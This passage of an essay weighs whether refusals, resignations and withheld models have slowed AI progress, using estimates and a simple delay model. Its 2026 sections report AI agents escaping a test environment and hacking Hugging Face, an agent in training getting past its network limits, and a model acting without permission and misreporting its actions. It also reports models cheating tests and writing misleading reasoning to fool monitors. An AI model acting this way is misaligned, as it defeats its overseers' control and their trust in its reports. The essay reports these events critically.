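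Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, thought this was far too low. He argued in the comments that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had attracted much less attention. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he estimated its effect as equal to $10 billion of extra investment in AI. No other capabilities-focused lab had its own RLHF system at the time, except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. He took this as a sign that the technique wasn't bound to arrive when it did.

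Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free and easy to use, and because the public hadn't noticed how much the underlying models had improved since GPT-3. He expected they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. The best direct comparison was between two OpenAI models released shortly before ChatGPT, one trained with RLHF and the other trained to imitate good answers. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. But OpenAI may also have trained them on different data, and another participant pointed out that ordinary tasks are a poor test of how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to provoke it.

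A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, began insulting and threatening users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that the technique could decide whether a product was fit to sell. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that models trained without RLHF did not. The guess about its training was unconfirmed, so Sydney is weak evidence for either view.

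Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about who would have done the work instead. Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had made a forceful case against the work. This matters for estimating the effect of abstention, because if the likely replacements share the abstainers' fears, a norm that deters the abstainers may deter them too, lowering the replacement fraction.

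Christiano conceded that there is a stronger objection to safety-minded people having helped train large language models in the first place than to their work on RLHF. But they did not supply the main ideas behind these models. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* notes that ordinary language researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design used in nearly all of them. Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on training transformers to predict text had no connection with safety either.

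### Estimates of how far the community sped AI up

Christiano and Habryka each guessed how much later powerful AI would have come if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, gave a much larger estimate during a debate about Open Philanthropy's grant, guessing that people with effective altruist or longtermist motives had brought powerful AI forward by 6 months to 3 years by working at OpenAI. He thought the effect of the money was tiny by comparison, and that most of these people would have worked there without the grant. He acknowledged that his estimate was higher than others he had heard. He still thought it was probably good overall that these people worked at OpenAI, because of the safety work they did and the influence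 they gained.

Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace wrote that the community had played a substantial part in founding all three companies and had a "quite large" effect on when powerful AI would arrive. They gave no number in that passage, which Marginal Revolution quoted in *EA, AI, and the rationality community*. In the discussion that followed, one participant guessed a speed-up of about five years, which surprised another, who had expected 10 to 40. A third put the chance of a speed-up of more than a decade at about 3 per cent.

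| Who made the estimate | What sped AI up | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |
| A commenter | Anthropic's existence | 3 to 5 months |
| Greenblatt | Safety-minded people's labour at OpenAI | 6 months to 3 years |
| A participant in the LessWrong discussion | The whole community | About 5 years |

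The commenter in the fourth row argued that competition from Anthropic led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. The writer he was answering objected that releasing a product some months early doesn't bring transformative AI forward by as much. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, the writer argued, its researchers would have kept working, GPT-4 would have been just as impressive, and politicians would have started paying attention later. The commenter maintained that the months he had counted were a minimum, because early investment compounds.

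All of these are informed guesses, not figures derived from data, and several of the people who made them were judging their own work or that of friends. The estimates also measure different things and partly overlap, so they can't be added up. For instance, Anthropic's effect on OpenAI's schedule and the effect of releasing ChatGPT partly cover the same few months.

### Testing the guesses

Christiano agreed with Habryka that ChatGPT might have raised total investment in AI by 2 to 5 per cent, and thought this would save one or two weeks. In the simple model of delay, with λ at 0.5 and the rate of progress growing by 0.5 a year, a permanent increase of 2 to 5 per cent in research inputs saves at most 7 to 18 days, close to his figure. Habryka thought this money did three to five times as much to advance general AI as the average dollar of AI investment, which makes it equivalent to an increase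 of 6 to 25 per cent and a saving of 3 to 12 weeks. He added some more for the chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race. Most of their disagreement is therefore about how much each dollar of this investment advanced general AI.

Greenblatt's range is harder to reach. At the same growth rate, a six-month delay requires a permanent cut of at least 22 per cent in the field's rate of progress, and a three-year delay requires 78 per cent. With λ at 0.5, the field would have to lose 39 per cent of its labour for a six-month delay and 95 per cent for a three-year delay, with none of it replaced. Safety-minded staff at OpenAI were never that large a part of AI research. Even the commenter's figure of three to five months for Anthropic would require the whole field to progress 12 to 19 per cent more slowly without the company, which had about 40 people in early 2022.

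Progress sped up by itself. If it had not, a much smaller loss of labour would have been enough. For a project that would take twelve years at a constant rate, permanently losing 8 per cent of the field's labour would cause a delay of six months, and losing 36 per cent would cause a delay of three years. A loss of 8 per cent is conceivable for the small part of the field that was working on large language models before 2020, but the people who joined later soon outnumbered them.

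Greenblatt's estimate makes more sense if the pioneers started the growth instead of just adding to it. Suppose that investors learned what large models could do from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and that without safety-minded staff nobody would have trained anything similar for some time. If latecomers make up half of any lost time, as guessed earlier, a six-month delay in transformative AI means that a model like GPT-3 would have appeared in 2021. A three-year delay means 2026, and a five-year delay means 2030.

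A one-year delay, the lower end of Greenblatt's range, seems quite plausible if these people set off the boom. The six-year upper end is much harder to believe, because every other company would have had to ignore the idea for most of a decade, even though Google had published the transformer in 2017 and computing kept getting cheaper for everyone.

### Google, Meta and China without the safety community

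Without OpenAI, Google was the company most likely to have made the same progress. By early 2022 it had the transformer, more computing power than OpenAI and its own large language models. It might still have moved slowly, since it had initially decided not to scale up language models aggressively and had a profitable search business to protect. Google sped up when OpenAI showed that the public wanted a chatbot. Otherwise it could have spent longer perfecting models that few people outside the company used.

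Facebook, now Meta, was already bidding for the same researchers as OpenAI in 2015. Those who chose OpenAI over large offers from Facebook would have added to Facebook's output if they had accepted, but they might have worked on different things. OpenAI's unusual contribution was to invest heavily in ever-larger general models, and the same people might not have done so in a laboratory whose leaders preferred other approaches.

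Chinese laboratories announced their own very large language models within about a year of GPT-3. They could evidently follow quickly, but they had OpenAI's published results to work from. If no American company had gone first, they would have had to discover for themselves that such models were worth the cost.

One participant in the LessWrong debate thought that cheap hardware would have limited any delay. Chip-makers would still have improved graphics processors to meet demand for video games, until hobbyists and start-ups could afford to try large models. He therefore expected that a world without the community would have reached human-level AI less than four years after ours, even if the community had given AI a ten-year head start. Other commenters think such a world would also have been more dangerous, partly because progress would have been more sudden.

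The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that one can separate the community's warnings from AI progress. He wrote on Marginal Revolution that people who predict doom have in practice done the most to accelerate AI. OpenAI's history partly supports him. Altman wanted to build AI because he took its power seriously and feared that Google would control it. If Cowen is right, abstaining from research and investment would have removed only part of the community's effect. To remove the rest, the community would also have had to stay quiet about the danger, which would have made it much harder to prepare for.

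### Why the opportunity has mostly gone

In 2015 Altman thought that a laboratory could compete with Google if it attracted many of the world's top 50 researchers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, told Musk a few months after the launch that nobody could build human-level AI yet because key ideas were missing, and that powerful ideas come from top people. While progress depended on such people, a few dozen refusals could have made a large difference. Musk considered recruiting so important that he offered to call anyone who seemed uncertain about joining.

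The same refusals would matter much less in 2026. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was more than a fifth of the donations that OpenAI's non-profit received. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 matched that grant roughly every six hours, and matched FTX's investment in the company about every four days.

Thousands of engineers know how to train a large language model and improve it with human feedback, and investors have seen that the results sell. If the community's largest effect was to show that this could be done, abstaining afterwards does not undo it. Even the writer who rejected the estimate of 3 to 5 months had worried in mid-2022 that a new company, however careful, would speed up the field. A year later, he thought such a company would do much less further harm because ChatGPT had already come out.

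Abstention could still have the kind of effect it could have had in 2015 if transformative AI turns out to need another idea that most of the industry considers unpromising. A handful of people might then be years ahead, as the early believers in large models were, and could choose not to publish the idea or start a company. But frontier developers now have the money to try many unpromising ideas at once, so someone else would probably find it sooner.

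## Refusals, resignations and withheld models within AI

For years, people in AI have turned down work, resigned, and withheld results and models, so there is now a record of what happened next. Nobody appears to have measured how much any of these decisions slowed the field. A rough substitute for that measurement is how long it took someone else to do the same work or release something equivalent.

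### A researcher and a contract

In February 2020 Joseph Redmon announced that he had stopped doing computer-vision research. He had created YOLO, a program that finds and labels objects in live video, and he said he could no longer ignore its military uses and the threat to privacy. Two months later Alexey Bochkovskiy and two researchers in Taiwan released YOLOv4, which was faster and more accurate than Redmon's last version. Another group released YOLOv5 that June.

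Two months may understate the delay, since Redmon had probably stopped some time before he said so. His second and third versions came out 16 months apart, while the fourth came two years after the third. If he would have kept up his earlier pace, his withdrawal delayed YOLO by about eight months. Object detection as a whole was delayed less, because Google researchers published a strong competitor in November 2019. Redmon had also made his code public, so others could build on it without him, and Bochkovskiy already maintained a popular version.

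In 2018 a much larger group at Google objected to the company helping the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against the work and around a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Employees can evidently win a concession without persuading most of their colleagues, since the signers made up less than 5 per cent of the workforce. That is far below the quarter or so needed to overturn an agreed name in Centola and colleagues' experiment.

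The Pentagon continued Project Maven without Google. Officials had nine months to find other suppliers before the contract ended, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the work. In 2024 the army gave Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to almost $1.3 billion. There is no public estimate of how long the change of supplier delayed the project, if at all.

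The protest also led Google to promise not to develop AI for weapons. Google dropped that promise in February 2025 and later signed a new Pentagon deal. Alex Turner, then at Google DeepMind, thought the deal lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. NDTV reports that he gathered more than 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition and sent the company's leaders a 25-page alternative. Google kept the deal, and Turner resigned. The company says it still opposes autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

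### Research and models that developers kept private

MIRI's policy of keeping most of its research private is the hardest of these decisions to judge, because outsiders don't know what it withheld. There may have been little for others to rediscover, since MIRI reported at the end of 2020 that the main research directions behind the policy had largely failed. It later turned to campaigning for an international halt to AI development.

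In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

Two master's students at Brown University released their own version of the full model in August, six months after OpenAI's announcement. They had used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. That month the chip-maker Nvidia announced that it had trained a language model more than five times as large. The staged release may have given people time to prepare for misuse, but it didn't delay research on larger models.

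GPT-2 is also a small example of the unilateralist's curse. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said in June 2019 that he had copied the model and would release it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. The Brown students released their version about two months later, so persuading Leahy delayed a public copy by two months at most.

Google and Anthropic both had chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google described one called Meena in January 2020 and a more advanced one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but did not offer either to the general public. Managers worried about safety and the company's reputation. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because it feared setting off a race.

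| Withheld work | Who released something comparable | Time until then |
|---|---|---|
| Redmon's next version of YOLO | Bochkovskiy and colleagues, April 2020 | 2 months after his announcement |
| Full version of GPT-2 | Two Brown students, August 2019 | 6 months |
| Meena | Facebook, April 2020 | 3 months |
| LaMDA | Former Google researchers, September 2022 | 16 months |
| Early Claude | OpenAI, November 2022 | About 4 months |

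"Comparable" is a loose standard, and the length of LaMDA's wait in particular depends on which later chatbot one counts. The former Google researchers in that row had helped build Google's chatbots and left to start a company after failing to get one released, so keeping the model private did not prevent Google from losing people who knew how to make another.

These decisions also delayed only the release of models, and the companies kept working in the meantime. Google kept improving LaMDA for almost two years and used it in the chatbot it rushed out in March 2023. Withholding the model slowed AI only by postponing the public excitement and investment that a popular chatbot would bring.

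That effect could have been substantial in Anthropic's case. ChatGPT came out three and a half months before GPT-4, which Christiano thought would have impressed the public anyway. Releasing Claude in the summer of 2022 might have brought the excitement forward by a similar period. If so, Anthropic's restraint could have delayed powerful AI by a few weeks, based on Christiano's estimate of ChatGPT's effect, or by two to four months, based on Habryka's. But this assumes that Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT, and a company of about 40 people would have struggled to serve tens of millions of users.

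### Researchers who resigned

Most of the well-known people who have left AI companies in protest worked on making AI safe. Besides Turner, NDTV mentions Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic and resigned in February 2026, and Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 complaining that safety had taken second place to products. When people like these quit, the company loses very little capabilities research. Leike joined Anthropic soon afterwards, so the field didn't lose his work either. OpenAI dissolved the team he had led, to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power.

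Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and left the AI industry, reducing the labour available for capabilities work. He had worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he considered it the more cautious company, according to The Straits Times' *They're playing with our lives* (2026). If the field had 4,000 equally productive researchers and nobody replaced him, his absence would delay transformative AI by about five and a half hours, assuming five years of work at a constant rate and λ = 0.5.

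Coxon wanted to change what his colleagues did by persuading them not to treat the race as inevitable. Unusually, two senior Anthropic researchers publicly backed some of his claims, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that employees at AI companies are more worried the more senior they are. He thinks commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors keep them building anyway.

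Coxon left, but the two senior men who supported his warning did not resign. Their support made the warning harder to dismiss as one person's eccentricity, but it also showed other staff at Anthropic that they could agree with him and still make the easier choice to stay.

The companies did not visibly slow down in response. The day after Coxon announced his departure, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model at the time. Amodei called for a slowdown later that month, but he had already signed a letter in July asking for one. Coxon is therefore unlikely to have changed Amodei's mind, though he may have affected the timing of the call.

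### The July letter and Anthropic's abandoned promise

The roughly 1,300 signatories of the July letter worked for frontier developers, Nolan reports, but none promised to stop working if the American government refused their request. The letter did not threaten their employers either, since at least one chief executive signed it.

If the same people had refused to work, their abstention would have been far larger than any so far. Suppose they were 1,300 of 20,000 equally productive researchers, all of them quit for good, and others made up half of the loss. In the simple model of delay, with five years remaining and λ at 0.5, they would delay transformative AI by about a month if the rate of progress stayed constant, or by at most 12 days if it grew by 0.5 a year. A law that stopped every developer for six months would cause a delay several times as long, so asking for one was reasonable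 even if the chance of success was modest.

By late November the signers had not got what they had asked for. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in September to suspend AI development until the country had a federal regulator, but President Trump had dismissed the need for a slowdown, saying the United States would lose to China.

Since 2023, Anthropic's safety policy had committed it to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. It withdrew that pledge in February 2026. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe.

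This is Scott Alexander's objection to shaming careful companies, and one of those companies has now adopted it. The objection may be right about rivals. But a promise to pause could also have reassured them, because two worried developers each have a reason to stop only if they expect the other to stop. A rival has little reason to trust a promise that a company may cancel when keeping it starts to look like a disadvantage. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted about two and a half years, and Google's promise about weapons lasted less than seven.

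Even without the pledge, Anthropic had taken steps by September to pause training while it investigated unauthorised actions by its models, according to Nolan. Whether a company pauses may depend less on a promise that nobody can enforce than on how alarmed its leaders are at the time.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks. The pause covered the training that prepares models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says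 it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, found a gap in the network settings and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most capable models, and internal work in which those models used tools. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

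During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents reached the internet through previously unknown weaknesses in the software, which OpenAI fixed before it restarted. So the pause probably made later training safer, even if it barely changed when transformative AI arrives.

The two pauses together lasted 25 days. Suppose OpenAI did a third of the world's frontier research and had stopped all of it for that long, while every rival carried on. With λ at 0.5, the field's rate of progress would have fallen by about 18 per cent, a loss of less than five days' progress over the 25 days. The real loss was smaller, because OpenAI stopped only part of its work and staff could plan their next experiments while they waited.

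The new precautions may cause more delay than the pauses, which are temporary, because slower procedures can hold up every later model. In August OpenAI wrote that meeting its stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, adds that the company's new requirements slow the release of models. OpenAI gives no figure for either delay, and it has an interest in looking careful.

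### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October 2026. In internal tests the model sometimes went ahead without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on staying within its authority and on explaining its actions to users. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety tests, and calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

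OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold back too. A company that uses an AI agent to edit its accounts doesn't want the agent to exceed its instructions and hide what it did. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, and that OpenAI had to choose between this persistence and keeping the model within its limits. An ordinary software company might delay a product because of similar faults, and people wouldn't call that abstention.

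OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an improved Astra than they would have with an October launch. They may have received a better model than the cancelled one because OpenAI had more time to improve it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI has not published a comparison with the cancelled model.

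Other developers kept improving their models in the meantime. Before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it on a general index of model performance, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Fable scored 65 on that index, Carbon 60 and GPT-6 Astra about 57. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, which was not enough to regain first place. Customers who wanted a more capable model in early November could buy one from a rival.

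### What staff caused and what incidents caused

Worried employees were protesting when the companies paused in 2026, but the dates make it hard to establish that the protests caused the pauses. The July letter appeared after the attack on Hugging Face, so both could have contributed to the August pause. Nolan describes the companies' pauses as partly a response to growing concern among researchers. OpenAI itself cites the attack and its models' growing ability to hack. It also told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack but part of a wider tightening of standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

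In September, OpenAI suspended work on its best models within days of an agent escaping. There is no sign that anyone had to threaten to resign. Staff mattered because they were watching the system and had the authority to switch it off.

Employees also did more than incidents did to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. The agent that escaped in September was a different model, and The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release after researchers raised concerns during testing. Raising concerns was their job, so they delayed the model by working at OpenAI. If they had all refused to join, OpenAI might have given the tests to people less worried by the results. The earlier incidents probably made managers more willing to listen.

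Accidents have done much more than staff protests to interrupt training, judging by cases in which only one of the two occurred. Google kept its Pentagon deal despite Turner's petition, and OpenAI released new models as planned in 2024 despite that year's resignations. The escape in September 2026 stopped training without a protest. Maven is the main exception, since employees changed Google's mind without an accident, but they were asking it to give up one small contract. These cases are too few to rule out that earlier protests contributed to the interruptions that followed accidents.

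### Doubts about models that are still secret

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe the companies' most powerful unreleased models can ever be safe to release. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some employees think researchers will solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

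The sources described two difficulties. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at passing them by cheating, including by getting round its safety rules. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but some of the newest models write down less of their reasoning or give a misleading version that satisfies the people checking it.

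One proposal is for AI companies to keep their best models internal and sell narrower products based on them. This could delay the transformation of the economy without delaying research. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. A company that can use such a model for its own AI research could keep advancing while the public sees nothing new. It would lose some revenue but could give its researchers chips that would otherwise serve customers.

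Secrecy also doesn't prevent accidents, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve its security. Such a delay is closer to what abstainers want than a withheld release is, but Anthropic did not say how long it lasted.

Politicians responded to the report quickly. Casar called for the employees to speak to the public directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Casar had already proposed suspending AI development, so the report gave him a new argument rather than changing his mind. But outsiders could not have supplied that argument, because they would not have known about the models.

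### The threat to leave

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks pressure on AI companies has achieved a lot for the effort put into it. He thinks this is because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear they will find it harder to keep and hire the people they need if staff come to see them as villains. If he is right, a capable person might delay AI more by joining a company and being ready to leave than by never joining.

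The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of this choice. Members of a failing organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Managers take complaints more seriously when they know the people complaining could leave. But if leaving is too easy, the members who care most go first, and nobody is left to complain. OpenAI's safety team lost its leaders in 2024 and then ceased to exist, which fits Hirschman's warning.

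Suppose 200 of a company's 4,000 researchers and engineers say they will leave unless it postpones a training run. Managers think each has a 25 per cent chance of going, and expect each departure to cost $5 million in recruitment and lost work. Refusing their demand would cost the company $250 million on average, so if it cares only about money, it should agree if postponing the run costs less than that. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $3.7 billion a month in the first nine months of 2026, so a delay that cost it a tenth of one month's revenue, about $370 million, would be too expensive.

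The 200 also speed the company up while they work there. In the simple model, with λ at 0.5 and others replacing half of any loss, their work saves it about four and a half days a year. They slow it down more than they would by staying away only if they win a longer delay than that every year. Such a delay is not hard to achieve, given that OpenAI's September pause alone lasted 11 days. But it counts only if it stops research, not just a product launch, and if the company would not have chosen it anyway.

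The most successful threat to leave an AI company was made to reinstate its chief executive, not to slow AI down. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. He returned within five days. Two of the directors who lost their seats, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism.

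This shows that staff can overrule the people formally in charge of a frontier developer. It also suggests why safety-minded staff have not done so. Nearly everyone at OpenAI signed the letter, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and many stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares, which Altman's dismissal had put in doubt. Someone who wants AI to slow down can't credibly threaten to join a rival, because the rival would also use their work to advance AI. They have to be ready to leave the industry and give up its pay, as Coxon did.

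Few people have shown that they are willing to resign. The signers of the July letter made no commitment to do so, and Coxon's two senior supporters stayed at Anthropic. Most of the people who spoke to Mills were understandably unwilling to be named, but managers can't tell from an anonymous complaint how many staff would leave. A written pledge to resign if, say, 500 colleagues also sign would let managers count them. It would also protect each signer from giving up a career alone and for nothing.

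Other kinds of pressure have won small concessions. Wiblin describes how Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law that would let only the Commerce Secretary ask a court to halt a model's training, with each order expiring after 45 days. The draft leaked, and critics attacked it online. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part limiting states' powers. Its proposed change would let states set standards for people who test AI models but would not let them halt training, the power Wiblin most wanted them to keep.

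In 2024 OpenAI also gave way over agreements that barred former employees from criticising the company. Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned and refused to sign one, even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. His willingness to lose so much drew attention. After journalists reported this and current staff objected, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares and released them from the agreements. This let former staff speak freely but did not change how fast OpenAI built its models.

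Companies can also fire discontented staff. Wiblin reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings in 2026. He thinks the reasons it first gave them were weak. OpenAI later said there was a larger breach of trust, without saying exactly what, and the Wall Street Journal linked the firings to an investigation into leaks. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, a company that was very afraid of losing safety researchers would probably have handled this differently.

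AI developers do fear losing staff, but there is no good evidence that this fear has ever made a frontier developer stop training a model. People who refuse to join can strengthen employees' threat to leave, because an employee is harder to replace if outsiders with the same skills won't take the job. But the threat weakens as AI does more of the research. A company that needs its engineers to write code in 2026 has to care what they think of it, and may not have to care as much once its models can do the same work.
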